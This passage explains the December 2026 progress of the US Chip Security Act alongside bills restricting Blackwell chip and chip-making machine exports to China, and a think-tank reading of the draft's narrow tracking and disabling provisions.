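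The bill has since come close to passing. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). One of the other bills would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the other would restrict exports of chip-making machines. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the text of the defence bill.

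Senator Elizabeth Warren, who supports all three, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged". The draft Chip Security Act is narrower. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the draft explicitly excludes consumer hardware and prohibits features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft also postpones any decision on slowing chips down or collecting data about their use until after a feasibility study. A limit on computation would need those functions, and the draft does not require them even in data centres.
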